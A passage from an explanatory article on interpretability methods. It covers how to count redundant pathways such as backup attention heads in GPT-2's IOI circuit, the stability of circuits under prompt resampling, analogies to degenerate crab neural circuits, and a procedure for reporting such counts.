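| Top eight by a gradient-based score | 2.70 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
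| Random heads | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The two versions of conditional co-ablation tie on the logit difference, but the ratio version matches the full distribution more closely. Of the two weakest selections, the next eight heads match the documented backups more closely than the gradient-based heads do on logit difference, but less closely on KL divergence. However, Méloux and colleagues found that KL divergence and the share of changed answers were highly correlated in all their experiments.

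The threshold for preserving a behavior can change the count even when the measured output is the same. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven name movers and backups, 49% of the logit difference remained. These heads are a cut set if preserving the behavior requires half the logit difference, but not if it requires 40% or only a preference for the correct name on most prompts. Reporting how much of the output remains lets readers apply their own threshold.

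### Which prompts

Even a different sample of prompts from the same task can change the circuit. Méloux and colleagues used bootstrapping to make 100 new datasets for each task, drawing prompts at random with replacement from the original set, and ran the whole search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the total number of distinct connections across the two circuits.

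| Source of the new dataset | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts for the same task | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Surprisingly, bootstrapping changes the circuits more than rewording the prompts does. One reason may be that a bootstrapped dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and repeats fill the rest. The comparison is also uneven because it includes no paraphrases of the subject–verb agreement prompts.

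Part of the instability comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's exact effect in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They caution that unstable circuits are consistent with there being several valid explanations but don't prove it, because a few connections near the selection threshold could be moving in and out of the circuit.

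A stable result on one task still can't distinguish copies from different mechanisms. The two word-detectors, A and B, rely on different clues. If 95% of the test prompts contain both clues and 5% contain only A's, removing B has no effect and removing A lowers average performance by 5%. A researcher who ignores effects that small would call A and B interchangeable, even though the network depends on A alone for the prompts that lack B's clue.

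Paclet and Duprat set three requirements for showing degeneracy: find several solutions that produce the same behavior, work out how each is organized, and test them under conditions that were not used to select them. They apply this standard to a well-known simulation by Prinz and colleagues of a circuit in the crustacean nervous system. The simulation covered about 20 million combinations of neurons and connection strengths, and about 2% met all fifteen criteria taken from biological recordings. This established that many solutions exist, but the simulation ran each one under a single condition, so it could not show whether they would respond alike under others.

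In brain surgery, too, the choice of test affected whether doctors found a deficit. They long believed that cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain, had no effect on behavior. As Paclet and Duprat recount, the deficits appeared only when researchers began to test each half separately.

### Two crab circuits that produce one rhythm

The crab stomach experiment mentioned at the start meets this requirement unusually well, because researchers know in detail how its two interventions, stimulating a neuron and applying a peptide, produce comparable rhythms. Rodriguez (2014) worked out both mechanisms in *Distinct Circuit States Enable State-dependent Flexibility in a Rhythm Generating Network*.

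Both rhythms depend on bursts in one neuron, which the rest of the circuit repeatedly inhibits. In the first rhythm, the stimulated neuron releases a substance that activates an excitatory current, and inhibition from the circuit regulates the release. In the second, a different current becomes available only after inhibition has made the bursting neuron's voltage more negative, so the neuron fires once the inhibition ends.

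Powell and colleagues then exposed both versions to the same two influences:

| Influence | Where it acts in the two versions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A hormone | The same current in the same neuron | Different |
| A sensory neuron | Different synapses | Similar |

The hormone had the same immediate target in both versions, but Rodriguez found that it had opposite effects on the two rhythms, so knowing where a perturbation acts is not enough to predict the response. The sensory neuron produced similar effects through different connections, which means that a similar response is not enough to infer a similar mechanism.

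Paclet and Duprat describe the two versions as degenerate under the hormone and redundant under the sensory input, because their definition considers only effects on the output. A count of mechanisms would give two in both cases, even though the sensory test does not distinguish them.

The experiment roughly resembles a language model that uses one mechanism on some prompts and another on others. It does not model a backup head, because neither version takes over when the other fails.

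Some mechanisms are also hard to count because they blend into each other. Morozova and colleagues studied pairs of crab neurons that inhibit each other and take turns firing. The turn can change because the active neuron stops inhibiting its partner (release) or because the partner overcomes the inhibition (escape). They found that circuits can shift between the two mechanisms, and that normal activity may not reveal which one is at work, even though the same perturbation can affect the two very differently.

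### Testing backup heads on other text

A comparable test of the IOI heads would first confirm that the backups compensate for the name movers on IOI sentences. It would then repeat the single and joint ablations on other text, such as recipes, code or lists of names. Heads that are copies would still have the same effects and compensate for each other on this text, while heads with different mechanisms would have different effects on some of it. For example, removing a name mover might damage the model's predictions on code when removing its backup did not.

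Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and documented backups together changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.09, less than removing the name movers and eight random heads (0.24). Either the name movers and backups do relatively little outside the task or other heads compensate for them. Because the researchers removed both groups together, the result doesn't establish whether the two groups have different effects on ordinary text. Removing each group separately on the same text would test this.

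They also repeated their experiments on held-out prompts, with other groups of heads and in other models. These tests show how widely the method applies, but not whether a particular head and its backup stay interchangeable when the task changes. Transfer tests on circuits and subspaces do change the inputs, but usually to check whether one mechanism works in several settings, not whether two mechanisms that agree in one setting diverge in another.

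### The size of the models

Researchers have run these methods on networks of very different sizes. The table gives a large example for each, not an upper limit.

| Method | Network | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every circuit | Two hidden layers of three neurons | Neurons and connections |
| Behavioral recovery rank | 152,970 parameters | Directions in weight space |
| Testing every coalition | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 10 attention heads |
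| Automated circuit search | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Connections |
| Distributed alignment search | A language model with 7 billion parameters | Subspaces of one layer |
| Ablating every head separately | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1,024 attention heads |
| Shapley values | Mixtral 8x7B, about 47 billion parameters | 256 experts |

Mixtral, the largest model in the table, has some of the coarsest units. One expert has about 176 million parameters, more than all of GPT-2 small. A study that finds no substitutes among experts could miss many among the components inside each expert, so its count isn't comparable with a count of heads in a small model.

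Results from small models may also not carry over to larger ones, so a method that gives a clear result in GPT-2 small needs to be checked again in each larger model. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits varied more in the billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and that training the model to follow instructions made little difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising and denoising ranked heads less consistently in larger GPT-2 models on the IOI and greater-than tasks.

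### Reporting a count

These results suggest a procedure for reporting how many pathways a network has:

1. **Fix the behavior.** Name the task, the output measure and the share of the output that counts as success before running any test. Report the full distribution as well as the main score.
2. **Fix the units.** State whether they are heads, connections, neurons or subspaces, and whether token positions count separately. If possible, repeat the analysis with a finer or coarser division.
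3. **Remove the candidates separately and together.** Report each loss, the joint loss and the interaction, along with the losses from random sets of the same size.
4. **Test whether each candidate is sufficient.** Disable the other candidates and leave the rest of the model intact. Then ablate everything outside the candidate as a stricter test. If the candidate passes only the first test, it depends on something outside the set.
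5. **Change the inputs.** Include prompts that should separate the proposed mechanisms, and report the results for each kind of prompt instead of one average.
6. **Change the replacement value.** Compare averages with values from other prompts, and include zero if the task is meant to cover everything the component carries.
7. **Resample the prompts.** Repeat the analysis on many samples and report how much the circuits and scores vary. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 bootstrapped datasets and an average overlap above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable.

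A complete report on the two word-detectors might say that A and B can each preserve at least 90% of the output on prompts with both clues, but only A can do so on prompts without B's clue, and that both results hold for two replacement values. If the results differ between replacement values, the report should give both counts.
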